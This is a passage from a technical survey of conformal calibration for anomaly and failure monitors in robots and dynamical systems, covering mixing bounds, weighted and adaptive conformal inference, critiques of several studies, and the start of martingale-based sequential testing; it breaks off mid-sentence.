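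$$\beta(\tau) = \max_k\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big((S_1,\dots,S_k, S_{k+\tau+1},\dots,S_{n+1}),\ (S_1,\dots,S_k, S'_{k+\tau+1},\dots,S'_{n+1})\big).$$

The primes mark the second run. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A process is mixing if $\beta(\tau)$ falls to zero as the gap $\tau$ grows.

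Barber and Pananjady introduce a second measure, the switch coefficient, which suits the rank argument better. With ten scores and a gap of five, one arrangement is scores 1 and 2 followed by 8, 9 and 10, and the other is scores 9 and 10 followed by 1, 2 and 3. Both consist of a piece of length two followed by a piece of length three, but the second arrangement puts the later piece first and ends with the third score. The switch coefficient $\Psi_{k,\tau}$ is the total variation distance between two such arrangements, where $k$ is the length of the final piece. Its average over all $k$ is $\bar\Psi_\tau$.

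For a score that depends only on the current step, and a score function built on separate data, their theorem is

$$P(\text{alarm at step } n+1) \;\le\; \alpha + \min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1} + \bar\Psi_\tau\right\}.$$

If the stream is also stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, then $\bar\Psi_\tau \le 2\beta(\tau)$. In the moving-average example, a gap of $t$ steps removes all dependence, so the excess is at most $t/(n+1)$, which is consistent with the simulation.

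In any list of $n+1$ scores, at most a fraction $\alpha$ lie above the list's $1-\alpha$ quantile, so a position picked at random holds an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. The proof bounds how much more likely an alarm is at the last position than at a random one. Deleting $\tau$ scores shifts the level of the quantile by at most $\tau/(n+1)$. Swapping the two remaining pieces puts score $k$ at the end and changes the probability of any event by at most $\Psi_{k,\tau}$. Averaging over $k$ gives the bound.

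When there are no ties, the same quantity limits how far the false-alarm rate can fall below $\alpha$. Barber and Pananjady also construct a stationary stream that nearly attains the bound. With a small probability, the scores rise steadily throughout the stream, so the last one is the highest. Otherwise, the scores are independent. This example shows that, at $\alpha = 0.1$, the mixing bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of about 4.4.

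The switch coefficient can be zero even when dependence never fades. Suppose a camera fault adds the same unknown constant to every score a robot produces, and the noise in the scores is i.i.d. Early scores then carry information about all later ones, so $\beta(\tau)$ does not fall to zero. But the scores are exchangeable, so switching the pieces does not change their joint distribution, and the original guarantee holds in full.

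Many monitors compute a score from the last $L$ steps as well as the current one, as Römer and colleagues do with their windowed sums. The mixing bound then becomes $(\tau + L)/(n-L+1) + 2\beta(\tau)$, where $\beta$ now refers to the underlying data. With $n = 1{,}000$, data that become independent after 20 steps and a window of 20, the excess could be 4.1 percentage points instead of 2. The bound also grows if the score function was trained on an earlier part of the same stream, because the first calibration steps resemble the training data too closely. The theorem accounts for this by leaving some of those steps out of the analysis, but the engineer does not have to discard them.

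### Numbers for a thousand steps

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, had already proved that ordinary split conformal prediction keeps approximately the right coverage on stationary, mixing data. Their bound on the coverage error is of order $\sqrt{\tau/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, while the newer bound has $\tau/n$. If dependence ends after $\tau = 20$ steps and the stream has $n = 1{,}000$ steps, $\sqrt{\tau/n}$ is about 14 percentage points and $\tau/n$ is 2.

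A toy stream allows a comparison that includes the constants. At each step, the score jumps to a new independent value with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps its previous value. The mixing coefficient is then the probability that no jump happens across the gap. The table gives the false-alarm rate at the next step for a target of 10 per cent and 1,000 calibration steps.

| Average time between jumps | Actual rate | Upper bound, Barber and Pananjady | Upper bound, Oliveira and colleagues |
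|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (independent) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 19% |
| 2 steps | 10.0% | 11.1% | 39% |
| 10 steps | 9.9% | 15.9% | 94% |
| 20 steps | 9.8% | 20.9% | none below 100% |

The actual rate stays just under the target because a repeated score ties with its copies in the calibration set, and a tie never raises an alarm. The bounds must also hold for streams with higher false-alarm rates. In the last row, even the sharper bound allows twice the target rate, because the jumps come at random and some scores last far longer than 20 steps. The best gap for that row is 89 steps.

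The older bound is loose even for independent scores because of how it is proved. Oliveira and colleagues first show that the threshold from the calibration set is close to the ideal threshold with high probability, and this step adds a term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ to the bound. In exchange, their approach also gives a second theorem, which bounds the share of alarmed steps over a long test stretch. They illustrated that theorem with 15,000 calibration steps and 15,000 test steps.

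In their simulations, the false-alarm rate was much closer to the target than their bound guarantees. With a 10 per cent target, and a series in which each value is $\lambda$ times the previous one plus fresh noise, the rate stayed below 11 per cent up to $\lambda = 0.99$. It reached 19 per cent at $\lambda = 0.999$ and 23 per cent at $0.9999$. The correlation takes about 69 steps to halve at $\lambda = 0.99$, and about 690 at $0.999$. In another simulation, where a hidden state switched between two values, the rate passed 12 per cent only when the probability of staying in the same state exceeded 0.999.

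These results probably overstate how well the method would work for robot monitors. Oliveira and colleagues predicted each value from the previous 11, so their scores measure prediction errors, which are usually much less correlated than the series itself. A monitor that scores each camera image on its own lacks this reduction in correlation, because consecutive images look alike and get similar scores.

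They also tested the method on one-minute returns for the euro, Brent crude oil and the S&P 500 index throughout 2021. The false-alarm rate was slightly above 10 per cent for all three. In that test they recalibrated every minute on the latest 500 values, so it gives little evidence of how a threshold set once and left in place would perform.

### One trajectory of a dynamical system

Strict stationarity is a strong assumption for a robot, which rarely behaves the same way just after being switched on as it does an hour later. Lee and Matni assume only that the system settles into a long-run distribution from any starting state and that the influence of the past fades. Their standard example is a stable linear system, $x_{t+1} = A x_t + w_t$, in which the effect of each random disturbance $w_t$ dies out. Its mixing coefficients shrink at least geometrically.

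They also prove a different kind of guarantee, one that holds with a stated confidence $1-\delta$ for the particular trajectory recorded. Set the threshold so that a share $\varepsilon$ of the $T$ recorded steps exceed it. In the long run, the rate of exceedances is then at most $\varepsilon + \gamma$, with

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\log\frac{s}{\delta - T\beta(s)}}.$$

The analysis splits the $T$ steps into $s$ groups by taking every $s$-th step, so each group has $m = T/s$ members far enough apart to be nearly independent. For the toy stream that jumps every two steps on average, with $T = 1{,}000$, $s = 20$ and 90 per cent confidence, $\gamma$ is 0.33, so a 10 per cent target guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 43 per cent. This bound applies to a typical step in the long run. To cover the actual next step, the analysis adds another term for the distance between the two steps'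 distributions.

If nothing pulls a drifting vehicle back to its course, its position is a random walk and never settles. Lee and Matni point out that a linear system like this, on the borderline of stability, does not mix, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Lee and Matni's other theorem drops mixing and requires only that the present not depend on the future. It gives each recorded step a weight. With equal weights, 1,000 steps and 90 per cent confidence, the error has two parts. One is 0.14, and the other, $\eta$, compares the expected false-alarm rate at the next step with the weighted average of the expected rates at past steps. The rate at the next step is what the engineer is trying to find, so $\eta$ must be estimated separately or assumed to be small. Lee and Matni suggest estimating it from data, which again requires limits on how fast the system changes, and perhaps several trajectories.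 Their proof also applies an inequality for a fixed threshold to a threshold computed from the same trajectory, without explaining why this is allowed. They report no experiments, so the paper is better read as an account of the assumptions needed than as a calibration method ready for use.

### Giving recent steps more weight

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, change how the threshold is computed. The user gives each calibration score a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with higher weights for steps expected to resemble the next one. The new step's score is still unknown, so the user sets it to infinity and gives it weight 1. The threshold is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of this weighted list. Setting every weight to 1 gives the usual conformal threshold.

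Their theorem requires no assumption about the data. With $\tilde w_i$ for the weight of step $i$ divided by the total weight, and $S^{(i)}$ for the sequence of scores $S$ after swapping score $i$ with the new one,

$$P(\text{alarm at step } n+1) \le \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(S, S^{(i)}\big).$$

Using the bound still requires an assumption, because the sum must be small and one cannot tell from the data whether it is. Barber and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a rough idea of how the data depart from exchangeability is often enough to choose sensible weights.

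The method works well for independent scores whose distribution drifts. If the weights shrink by a factor of 0.99 for each step back in time and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per step in total variation distance, the excess is at most 2 percentage points. If the distribution instead changed abruptly 300 steps ago, the same weights limit the excess to $0.99^{300}$, about 5 percentage points, however large the change was.

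Correlation loosens the bound more. In the toy stream, which jumps every 20 steps on average, suppose we swap the new score with one from the middle of the recording. Before the swap, a score differs from both its neighbours only if two jumps come in a row, which has probability $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. After the swap, the new score almost certainly differs from both its neighbours. This makes the swap easy to detect, so the total variation distance between the original and swapped streams is above 0.99 for all but the most recent hundred or so steps. With equal weights, the bound then exceeds 100 per cent, although the actual rate is 9.8 per cent. Barber and Pananjady therefore cut a gap and switch long pieces instead of single scores, which keeps most neighbours together.

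A good predictive model can make the weighted bound useful again, because the bound depends only on the scores. Barber and colleagues give an example in which the inputs to a regression are correlated over time but the noise is independent. Swapping two data points is then easy to detect from the raw data but almost impossible to detect from the prediction errors once the sample is large.

In their simulations, which used independent data, weighting cut the miss rate from 16.5 to 11.6 per cent when the relationship between inputs and output changed abruptly, and from 16.2 to 11.2 per cent when it drifted. The target was 10 per cent. On 3,444 half-hourly records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, weighting cut the rate from 14.8 to 11.0 per cent. When they shuffled the same records, the unweighted method's miss rate was 10.1 per cent, so the order of the data had caused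 the excess. They attribute the excess to a noisier period in the middle of the record.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size. With a decay factor of 0.99, the weights add up to about 100 and are equivalent to roughly 200 equally weighted scores, even if the stream contains a million. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that the achieved rate can vary greatly between calibration sets when the sample is this small. The weight at infinity is about 1 per cent of the total, so no target below about 1 per cent has a finite threshold. The weights also favour recent steps only if someone keeps adding new normal data, which makes the method similar to updating the threshold online.

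### What a per-step bound leaves open

Barber and Pananjady bound the probability of an alarm at one future step, not the per-rollout rate. Splitting a per-rollout budget across steps fails quickly because the bound's error term does not shrink with the target. In a 100-step task with a 10 per cent total budget, each step gets 0.1 per cent. If dependence ends after 20 steps and the calibration stream has 1,000 steps, the error term adds 2 percentage points at each step. Even if the same bound held at every later step, the total over the task would exceed 100 per cent. Reducing the error term to 0.1 percentage points would take about 20,000 calibration steps, and the total bound would still be 20 per cent. Barber and colleagues likewise note that the additive error in their own result matters most when the target is very low.

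Oliveira and colleagues' theorem for a long test stretch bounds the share of steps that raise an alarm, but not how those alarms cluster. In the toy stream that jumps every 20 steps on average, an alarm at one step is followed by an alarm at the next about 95 per cent of the time, so the 10 per cent rate greatly understates the chance of an alarm just after another.

The mixing bounds also require a value for $\beta(\tau)$, which engineers rarely have. The coefficient covers every event that could link the past with the future, so a plot of correlations cannot determine it. For example, a series can have uncorrelated values and still alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Oliveira and colleagues call the assessment of mixing on real data delicate, and for their financial series they relied on earlier findings that correlations vanish quickly. Slow causes of dependence are the most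 troublesome, because a thousand steps recorded on one warm afternoon contain no evidence about dependence that lasts for a season.

Tasks with phases are not stationary. Suppose a robot repeats a 100-step cycle in which the grasp takes 10 steps and always produces higher scores than the rest. The 90 per cent quantile of all the scores then falls at the boundary between the two groups, and nearly every grasp step raises an alarm. The average false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, as intended, but every cycle contains false alarms. Starting the clock at a random point in the cycle makes the process formally stationary, but the phase at one step still determines the phase at every later step, so the dependence never fades. Oliveira and colleagues sketch an extension to changing distributions whose error bound includes the distance between the score distribution at the test step and the average distribution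 over the calibration steps, which is 0.9 for a grasp step. Calibrating on whole rollouts handles the phases better when the cycles are clearly separated and similar enough to treat as exchangeable.

### A test on racing cars

In *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring*, Kotla (2026) tried the plain recipe on telemetry from 19 drivers in the 2023 Italian Grand Prix at Monza and reported that it failed. The aim was to warn of traction loss in racing cars before it happened. For each driver, a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, learned to predict the ratio of engine speed to ground speed from throttle, brake, gear and speed. The anomaly score was the size of the prediction error. The threshold was the 95th percentile of these errors in the first half of the race, and the second half supplied 55,563 test samples.

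The threshold flagged 23.4 per cent of normal samples on average, and between 19.4 and 28.5 per cent for individual drivers. A correctly calibrated threshold would have flagged about 5 per cent. Kotla's main proposal was to apply the same threshold to the moving standard deviation of the scores over 20 samples. That version flagged 15.3 per cent, ranging from 7.5 to 31.7. It predicted none of the 14 recorded incidents, while the plain threshold predicted one, about seven seconds ahead.

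Kotla offers three explanations. The incidents were all laps deleted because a car left the track, which can happen without loss of traction. Both detectors raised so many flags that a match between a flag and an incident would mean little. A standard test also found correlated errors for all 19 drivers, which violates exchangeability and may have contributed to the high flag rates. Kotla recommends better incident labels, calibration methods made for dependent data, more races and an explicit limit on false alarms.

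Correlation is unlikely to be the main cause of the excess. Each driver had roughly 2,900 calibration samples, so under the bound of Barber and Pananjady, stationary dependence that ends after $t$ samples can add at most about $t/2{,}900$ to the false-alarm rate. Raising the rate from 5 to 23.4 per cent would require dependence across more than 500 samples. Bunching changes the spacing of flags but not their average number, which counts against Kotla's suggestion that runs of consecutive flags inflate the apparent rate.

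The study's design suggests simpler explanations. Kotla fitted the forest to the same half of the race that supplied the threshold. This reuse probably made the threshold too low, because random forests fit their training data very closely. Fuel loads, tyres and traffic also change between the two halves of a race. The 5 per cent target did not apply to the moving standard deviation, because its threshold came from a different quantity.

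The detection results are weaker evidence still. Even if the 14 incidents were independent, missing all of them would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A deleted lap also shows only that the car left the track somewhere on that lap, so the 12-second window used to match flags with incidents may have covered the wrong part of it. Fitting the forest on one stretch of the race, setting the threshold on a later one and testing on a third would avoid reusing data. Shuffling the samples before splitting them, as Barber and colleagues did with the electricity records, would then show how much of the remaining excess comes from the order of the samples.

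## Adjusting the threshold while the system runs

The bounds for a single correlated stream assume that dependence fades or that the distribution changes slowly, and an engineer can rarely check either. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid both assumptions by correcting the threshold after every outcome. Their method raises the threshold when errors are too frequent and lowers it when they are too rare. The long-run frequency of errors then approaches the target for every sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm.

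### The update rule and its bound

At step $t$ the threshold is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of earlier scores, where $\alpha_t$ is a working level that moves around the target $\alpha$. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the new score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

with a fixed step size $\gamma > 0$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which raises the threshold, and a step without an error raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.001. Nine quiet steps cancel one error, so $\alpha_t$ can hold its level only if one step in ten is an error.

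The working level $\alpha_t$ can leave the range from 0 to 1. At 0 or below, the threshold is infinite and no error can happen. At 1 or above, the threshold is minus infinity and every step is an error. These conventions keep $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Each step changes $\alpha_t$ by less than $\gamma$, so it could fall below $-\gamma$ only by stepping down from a negative value. But a negative level rules out an error, so the next step goes up. The upper limit follows in the same way.

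Adding up the updates from step 1 to step $T$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

Because $\alpha_{T+1}$ lies between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, the gap between the average error and the target is at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The argument does not use probability, so the bound holds for every individual run. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, it equals $91/T$. It is this large mainly because it also covers error rates below the target. Monitors mainly need a limit on too many errors, and the error rate can exceed the target by at most $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$, or $11/T$.

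| Steps | Bound on the gap in either direction | Bound on the excess over the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

After 300 steps, the two-sided bound allows any error frequency from zero to 40 per cent. A 100-step rollout may contain about 20 errors, rather than the 10 expected at the target rate, if the first 12 steps are all errors and one in every ten steps is an error after that. The bound applies to the per-step frequency, so it does not limit the share of rollouts with an alarm, even if $\alpha_t$ carries over from one rollout to the next.

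Gibbs and Candès argue that nobody can do much better early on without knowing how good the first threshold is. They consider a simplified case in which one level $\alpha^*$ is always right. If $\alpha^*$ is 0.01 and the method starts at 0.1, their formula gives an average error of about 12.8 per cent over the first 300 steps.

### Where the method works well

The method suits forecasting because the forecaster always learns the true value later. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target error rate of 10 per cent and $\gamma = 0.005$, and measured the error frequency over windows of 500 trading days. They show four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, the error frequency for those four stayed within the range expected if errors occurred independently with a probability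 of 10 per cent. Gibbs and Candès also report good results for the other eight.

They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting vote totals in about 3,000 counties that reported in order of time zone. The fixed level failed badly whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive one stayed near its target.

The choice of score still affects how steady the adaptive method's error frequency is. The frequency swung much more widely when volatility errors were measured in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility. A larger step size partly corrected this, but it also makes the threshold fluctuate more. Even on steady, independent scores with $\gamma = 0.01$, the working level keeps fluctuating around 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

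Under stronger assumptions, Gibbs and Candès bound the error probability at a single step as well. A hidden state drives the data, the score function and calibration set stay fixed, and the algorithm has run long enough to forget its start. In the ideal case where level and error probability coincide, the mean squared gap from the target is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}\,D + \frac{\gamma}{2},$$

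where $D$ is the average change in the correct level from one step to the next. If $D$ is 0.0001, the best step size is about 0.014 and the bound is about 0.014, which corresponds to a typical gap of 12 percentage points. For a 10 per cent target that is a weak assurance about any particular step.

### Steadier thresholds

The original rule has a drawback when the target is low. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, one error lowers the working level to about $-0.009$, and each step without an error raises it by only 0.00001. The threshold therefore stays infinite for about 900 steps, during which the monitor can't detect anything.

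Quantile tracking updates the threshold $q_t$ instead of a level, using $q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma_t(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha)$. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, prefer it because the threshold stays finite after a run of errors. The threshold can still rise above every score the system can produce, which has the same effect as an infinite threshold until it comes down.

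The step size $\gamma_t$ may change over time. For scores between 0 and $B$ and steps that only shrink, the general bound that Zhao and colleagues quote becomes $(B+\gamma_1)/(T\gamma_T)$. Shrinking steps let the threshold settle when the stream is steady, but they slow the response to a late change. Zhao and colleagues instead make each step proportional to the largest recent score, so that it suits the current scale of the errors.

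Conformal PID control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Emmanuel Candès and Ryan Tibshirani published in 2023, is named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers used in industry. Its proportional part is quantile tracking. The integral part adds a correction based on the sum of all past deviations, so the correction grows if errors stay too frequent. In place of a derivative, the method uses a model that forecasts the next score, which helps when scores rise and fall in a regular pattern.

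### A perfect average from a useless monitor

A rule can meet the long-run average without using the data. For example, if the threshold is minus infinity at every tenth step and infinity at the other nine, the monitor raises an alarm at exactly one step in ten. Its alarm rate then differs from a 10 per cent target by less than $1/T$, which is much smaller than the $91/T$ above.

Adaptive conformal inference turns into nearly the same thing if the step size is too large. With $\gamma = 10$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, an error lowers the working level to $-8.9$, and nine silent steps bring it back to 0.1. If there is no error at 0.1, the level rises to 1.1, which forces an alarm at the next step, and eight silent steps follow. Either way, each cycle of ten steps contains exactly one alarm, and the score affects only whether it comes at the first step or the second. Yet the theoretical bound improves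 to $1.09/T$.

A bound on regret gives some protection against this. Regret is the total loss of the thresholds used minus that of the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight, where the loss grows with the distance between threshold and score. Thresholds that alternate between extremes have high regret. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, citing later work by Gibbs and Candès, and claim regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for their own version of the update. The standard argument they rely on gives that rate only if the step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their algorithm uses a constant step size, for which the argument gives a bound that grows in proportion to $T$.

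### When the error is an alarm

In forecasting, $\mathrm{err}_t$ records whether the forecast was wrong. In a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the score passes the threshold, it records only whether an alarm was raised, regardless of whether the robot is healthy or broken. The rule therefore holds the total frequency of alarms near $\alpha$, counting false and correct alarms alike.

The monitor keeps raising alarms even when the robot is healthy, because the threshold adjusts to hold the alarm rate at its target. If the robot's movements become smoother and its scores fall, the threshold falls too, until alarms return to the target rate. With ten scores a second and a target of 1 per cent, the operator gets an alarm every ten seconds on average for as long as the robot runs.

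Adjusting the threshold eventually hides a lasting fault. Suppose a large, fixed calibration set comes from healthy operation, and a fault then pushes every score above all of it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, starting from a level of 0.1, the monitor raises 12 alarms in a row. The level is then $-0.008$ and the threshold is infinite. From then on, nine silent steps alternate with one alarm for as long as the fault lasts. A healthy robot triggers alarms at the same frequency, so anyone who missed the first burst cannot tell from the later alarms that there is a fault.

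The working level still indicates a fault, because it hovers near zero instead of near 0.1. An engineer could watch for a long departure from 0.1 and treat it as a sign of trouble, but this works only while the calibration set stays fixed. Gibbs and Candès recalculated their quantiles from the last 1,250 trading days, and Wu and colleagues use the last 200 scores. With a window of 200, faulty scores have replaced all the healthy ones after 200 steps, and the working level returns to normal too.

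*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of absorption as an advantage. Its detector takes forecasts from a large pre-trained model and uses weighted past errors to turn the forecast error at each of 15 horizons into a conformal p-value. The anomaly score is the median of these p-values. Every ten observations, the detector adjusts the weights so that recent p-values spread more evenly between 0 and 1. The paper reports that the detector picks up the transition into an anomalous stretch and then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution", which keeps the number of alarms down. This is useful if the machine has moved to a new but acceptable way of working, but if a bearing is failing, the alarms die away while the damage continues.

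Their simulations included only harmless changes. Over 6,000 steps, the mean of a signal either drifted or jumped every 500 steps. In 15 repetitions, the adaptive p-values were closer to the true ones than p-values computed from a window of 2,000 equally weighted scores or from only the first 100 scores.

Martinez Gil and colleagues then tested the methods on seven collections of real signals with labelled anomalies. With the forecasting model Chronos, the adaptive detector flagged 7.7 per cent of normal steps on average, against 11.1 per cent for a conformal mapping fixed in advance and 12.3 per cent for a bell curve fitted to the errors. The methods ranked in the same order with two other forecasting models. They measured these false-alarm rates at the threshold that gave each method the best detection measure on the labelled test data, not at a preset target. An operator doesn't have those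 labels, so couldn't choose the threshold this way. The actual rate differed from the chosen level by 2.5 percentage points on average for the adaptive method and 3.8 for the fixed conformal one, and results varied a great deal between collections.

One of their main detection measures also hides absorption. It gives full credit for an anomalous stretch if the detector flags any step in it, so a detector that raises alarms only at the onset scores as well as one that alarms throughout. With Chronos, the adaptive detector scored 0.912 on this measure, against 0.863 for the fixed mapping, and 0.355 against 0.310 on a stricter measure that counts each step separately. The claimed guarantee is also doubtful, because it relies on a theorem by Barber and colleagues that requires weights fixed in advance, and this detector learns its weights from the scores.

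### Finding out which alarms were false

To control only the false-alarm rate, the update must skip faulty steps and leave $\alpha_t$ unchanged after them. If someone labels every step so that this is possible, the proof above applies to the normal steps alone, and a lasting fault no longer moves the threshold.

This takes a lot of labelling, because someone has to judge the silent steps as well as the alarms. A scheme that needs less labelling is to check only the alarms, setting $\mathrm{err}_t$ to 1 for a false alarm and to 0 at every other step. The limit on excess false alarms still holds, but the working level now rises throughout a fault. During a fault of 1,000 steps, no alarm is false, so the level climbs from 0.1 to 1.1. After the repair, the threshold is minus infinity, and the monitor raises about 100 extra false alarms before the level returns to 0.1.

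Delayed outcomes are another problem. Gibbs and Candès designed their method for outcomes that arrive at every step and list delayed or batched outcomes as an open problem, but a robot's success is often clear only at the end of its task. An engineer could then update the threshold once per successful rollout, using the rollout's highest score. This would control the share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm, without assuming exchangeability. The table above still applies, with rollouts in place of steps, so a two-sided gap below 1 percentage point requires more than 9,000 successful rollouts. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether that rollout would have succeeded.

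### An expert who answers some of the time

Zhao and colleagues adapt quantile tracking to labels that arrive only now and then. In their setting, a robot learns from a human expert, and the label at each step is the action the expert would have taken. An error means that this action falls outside an interval around the robot's own choice. If $p_t$ is the probability of seeing the label at step $t$, and $\mathrm{obs}_t$ is 1 when it arrives and 0 otherwise, the update is

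$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma_t}{p_t}(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha)\,\mathrm{obs}_t.$$

Dividing by $p_t$ makes up for the missing labels. If the expert answers one time in ten, each answer moves the threshold ten times as far, and the average movement is the same as with full feedback.

Zhao and colleagues state a bound on the gap between the error frequency and the target $\alpha$ in every run. For a constant step size $\gamma$ and a constant probability $p$ that the expert answers, the bound is $(B+\gamma/p)/(\gamma T)$, where $B$ is the upper limit on scores and $T$ is the number of steps. It cannot hold for every run. For example, if scores always equal 0.5, $B = 1$, the threshold starts at 0, $\alpha = \gamma = p = 0.1$ and $T = 30$, the bound is 0.67. With probability $0.9^{30}$, about 4 per cent, the expert never answers, so the threshold never moves and every step is an error, which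 makes the gap 0.9. The proof averages over which labels arrive while holding the errors fixed, but the errors depend on which earlier labels arrived. With fixed step sizes and answer probabilities, the same argument does bound the gap for the *expected* error frequency, so the result applies to the average over many runs. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the guarantee is asymptotic and robot deployments are short.

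With ConformalDAgger, the method of Zhao and colleagues, a robot asks an expert for help when its interval becomes wide. The robot therefore watches the adjusted threshold for signs of change, as an engineer could watch the working level. In simulation, the robot moved a cup to a goal over 15 episodes, each with two attempts of at most 100 steps, and the expert switched to a different goal at episode 5. The expert stepped in unprompted at 20 per cent of steps. At the switch, the share of steps with expert input rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent with ConformalDAgger. It stayed near 30 per cent with EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method that asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree. The error frequency of ConformalDAgger peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while that of EnsembleDAgger peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. An error frequency of 0.2 is still twice the target of 0.1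 that Zhao and colleagues set in their other experiments.

In another test, a real arm with seven joints wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. The policy had learned from 50 straight-line demonstrations. When the expert changed to a zigzag, the robot requested up to about 35 time steps of help. With an unchanged expert, its interval stayed below the limit in the episode examined. When the chance of an answer is 20 per cent, one observed error widens the interval on that side by about two thirds of the largest recent error. Such large updates help in a short episode but make the threshold jumpy.

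The limit on the interval's width has no guarantee of its own. Zhao and colleagues tuned it by hand so that the robot asked few questions in the first episodes, and chose 0.06 in the simulation. At 0.03, the robot asked for help 70 to 80 per cent of the time before anything had changed, and at 0.18 or above it could fail to ask at all. Conformal calibration was meant to replace hand-set thresholds of this kind, but here it controls only the interval, and the rate of needless requests still depends on such a threshold.

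### Weighting errors by the harm they do

Human labels are unnecessary if the error can be measured from the system's next state. Wu and colleagues use this in a controller that must stay inside a permitted region. A model predicts the safety margin that each action will leave, and the controller accepts only actions whose predicted margin is at least the current threshold. The score is the size of the prediction error, which is known one step later. The method aims to limit departures from the region, which for a monitor corresponds to limiting missed failures, but it does not bound false alarms.

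The standard update treats slight and disastrous departures alike. Wu and colleagues replace $\mathrm{err}_k$ at step $k$ with the loss $L_k = \mathrm{err}_k(1+\beta c_k)$, where $c_k$ is the severity of the departure, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The long-run average of $L_k$ tends to $\alpha$ by the argument given earlier. Each departure implies a prediction error larger than the threshold, so in the long run the frequency of departures is at most $\alpha$ and their severity, averaged over all steps, is at most $\alpha/\beta$. These bounds require an acceptable action to exist at every step, even when the threshold is at its maximum. Wu and colleagues suggest a backup such as emergency braking.

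The weighting can make the controller cautious for a long time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\beta = 100$, a single departure with the largest weight lowers the working level from 0.1 to about $-0.91$, and the threshold then stays at its maximum for roughly 900 steps.

They tested the method on four simulated systems, including a pendulum and a car on a hill, for 10,000 steps each. The dynamics changed over time, and the task goals were chosen to pull the system towards the forbidden region. The table gives some of their results for the car. Task costs are in thousandths, and lower is better.

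| Method and target | Steps outside the region | Average cost of departures | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 5.98% | 3.76 | −2.06 |
| Conformal PID, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 5.90% | 3.41 | −2.05 |
| Cost-aware, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.53% | 0.79 | −1.91 |
| Standard, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.89% | 0.23 | −1.94 |

With the same target, the cost-aware rule had about three quarters fewer departures than the standard rule, and its average cost stayed under the guaranteed limit of 0.001. The standard rule with a target of 0.01 did better on all three measures than the cost-aware rule with a target of 0.1, although Wu and colleagues conclude that the cost-aware rule is superior. These figures come from one system and one random seed, so they don't show which rule is better in general, but they suggest that much of the improvement comes from greater caution, which an engineer can also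 get by choosing a smaller $\alpha$.

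## Accumulating evidence before raising an alarm

An adaptive threshold holds the long-run alarm rate at its target, so a monitor that runs long enough on a healthy machine will raise any number of false alarms. Sequential testing sets a stricter standard by limiting the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, even though it checks its score at every step and could raise one at any of them. A fixed per-step alarm rate doesn't meet this standard because it limits only how often false alarms occur, so the monitor has to carry evidence over from one step to the next.

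### Evidence as a gambler's capital

We can compute a conformal p-value at every step by ranking each new score among all the scores so far, using a random draw to smooth the ranks and break ties. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They are independent because the rank of the newest score carries no information about the order of the earlier ones.

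Now imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets at every step that the next p-value will be small. A bet is a function $f(p)$ that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. Each p-value multiplies the capital by $f(p)$, so after $t$ steps the capital is

$$M_t = f(p_1)\, f(p_2) \cdots f(p_t).$$

While the scores are exchangeable, each bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. Such a process is called a test martingale. A large capital is evidence that the scores are not exchangeable. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often the capital grows large by luck:

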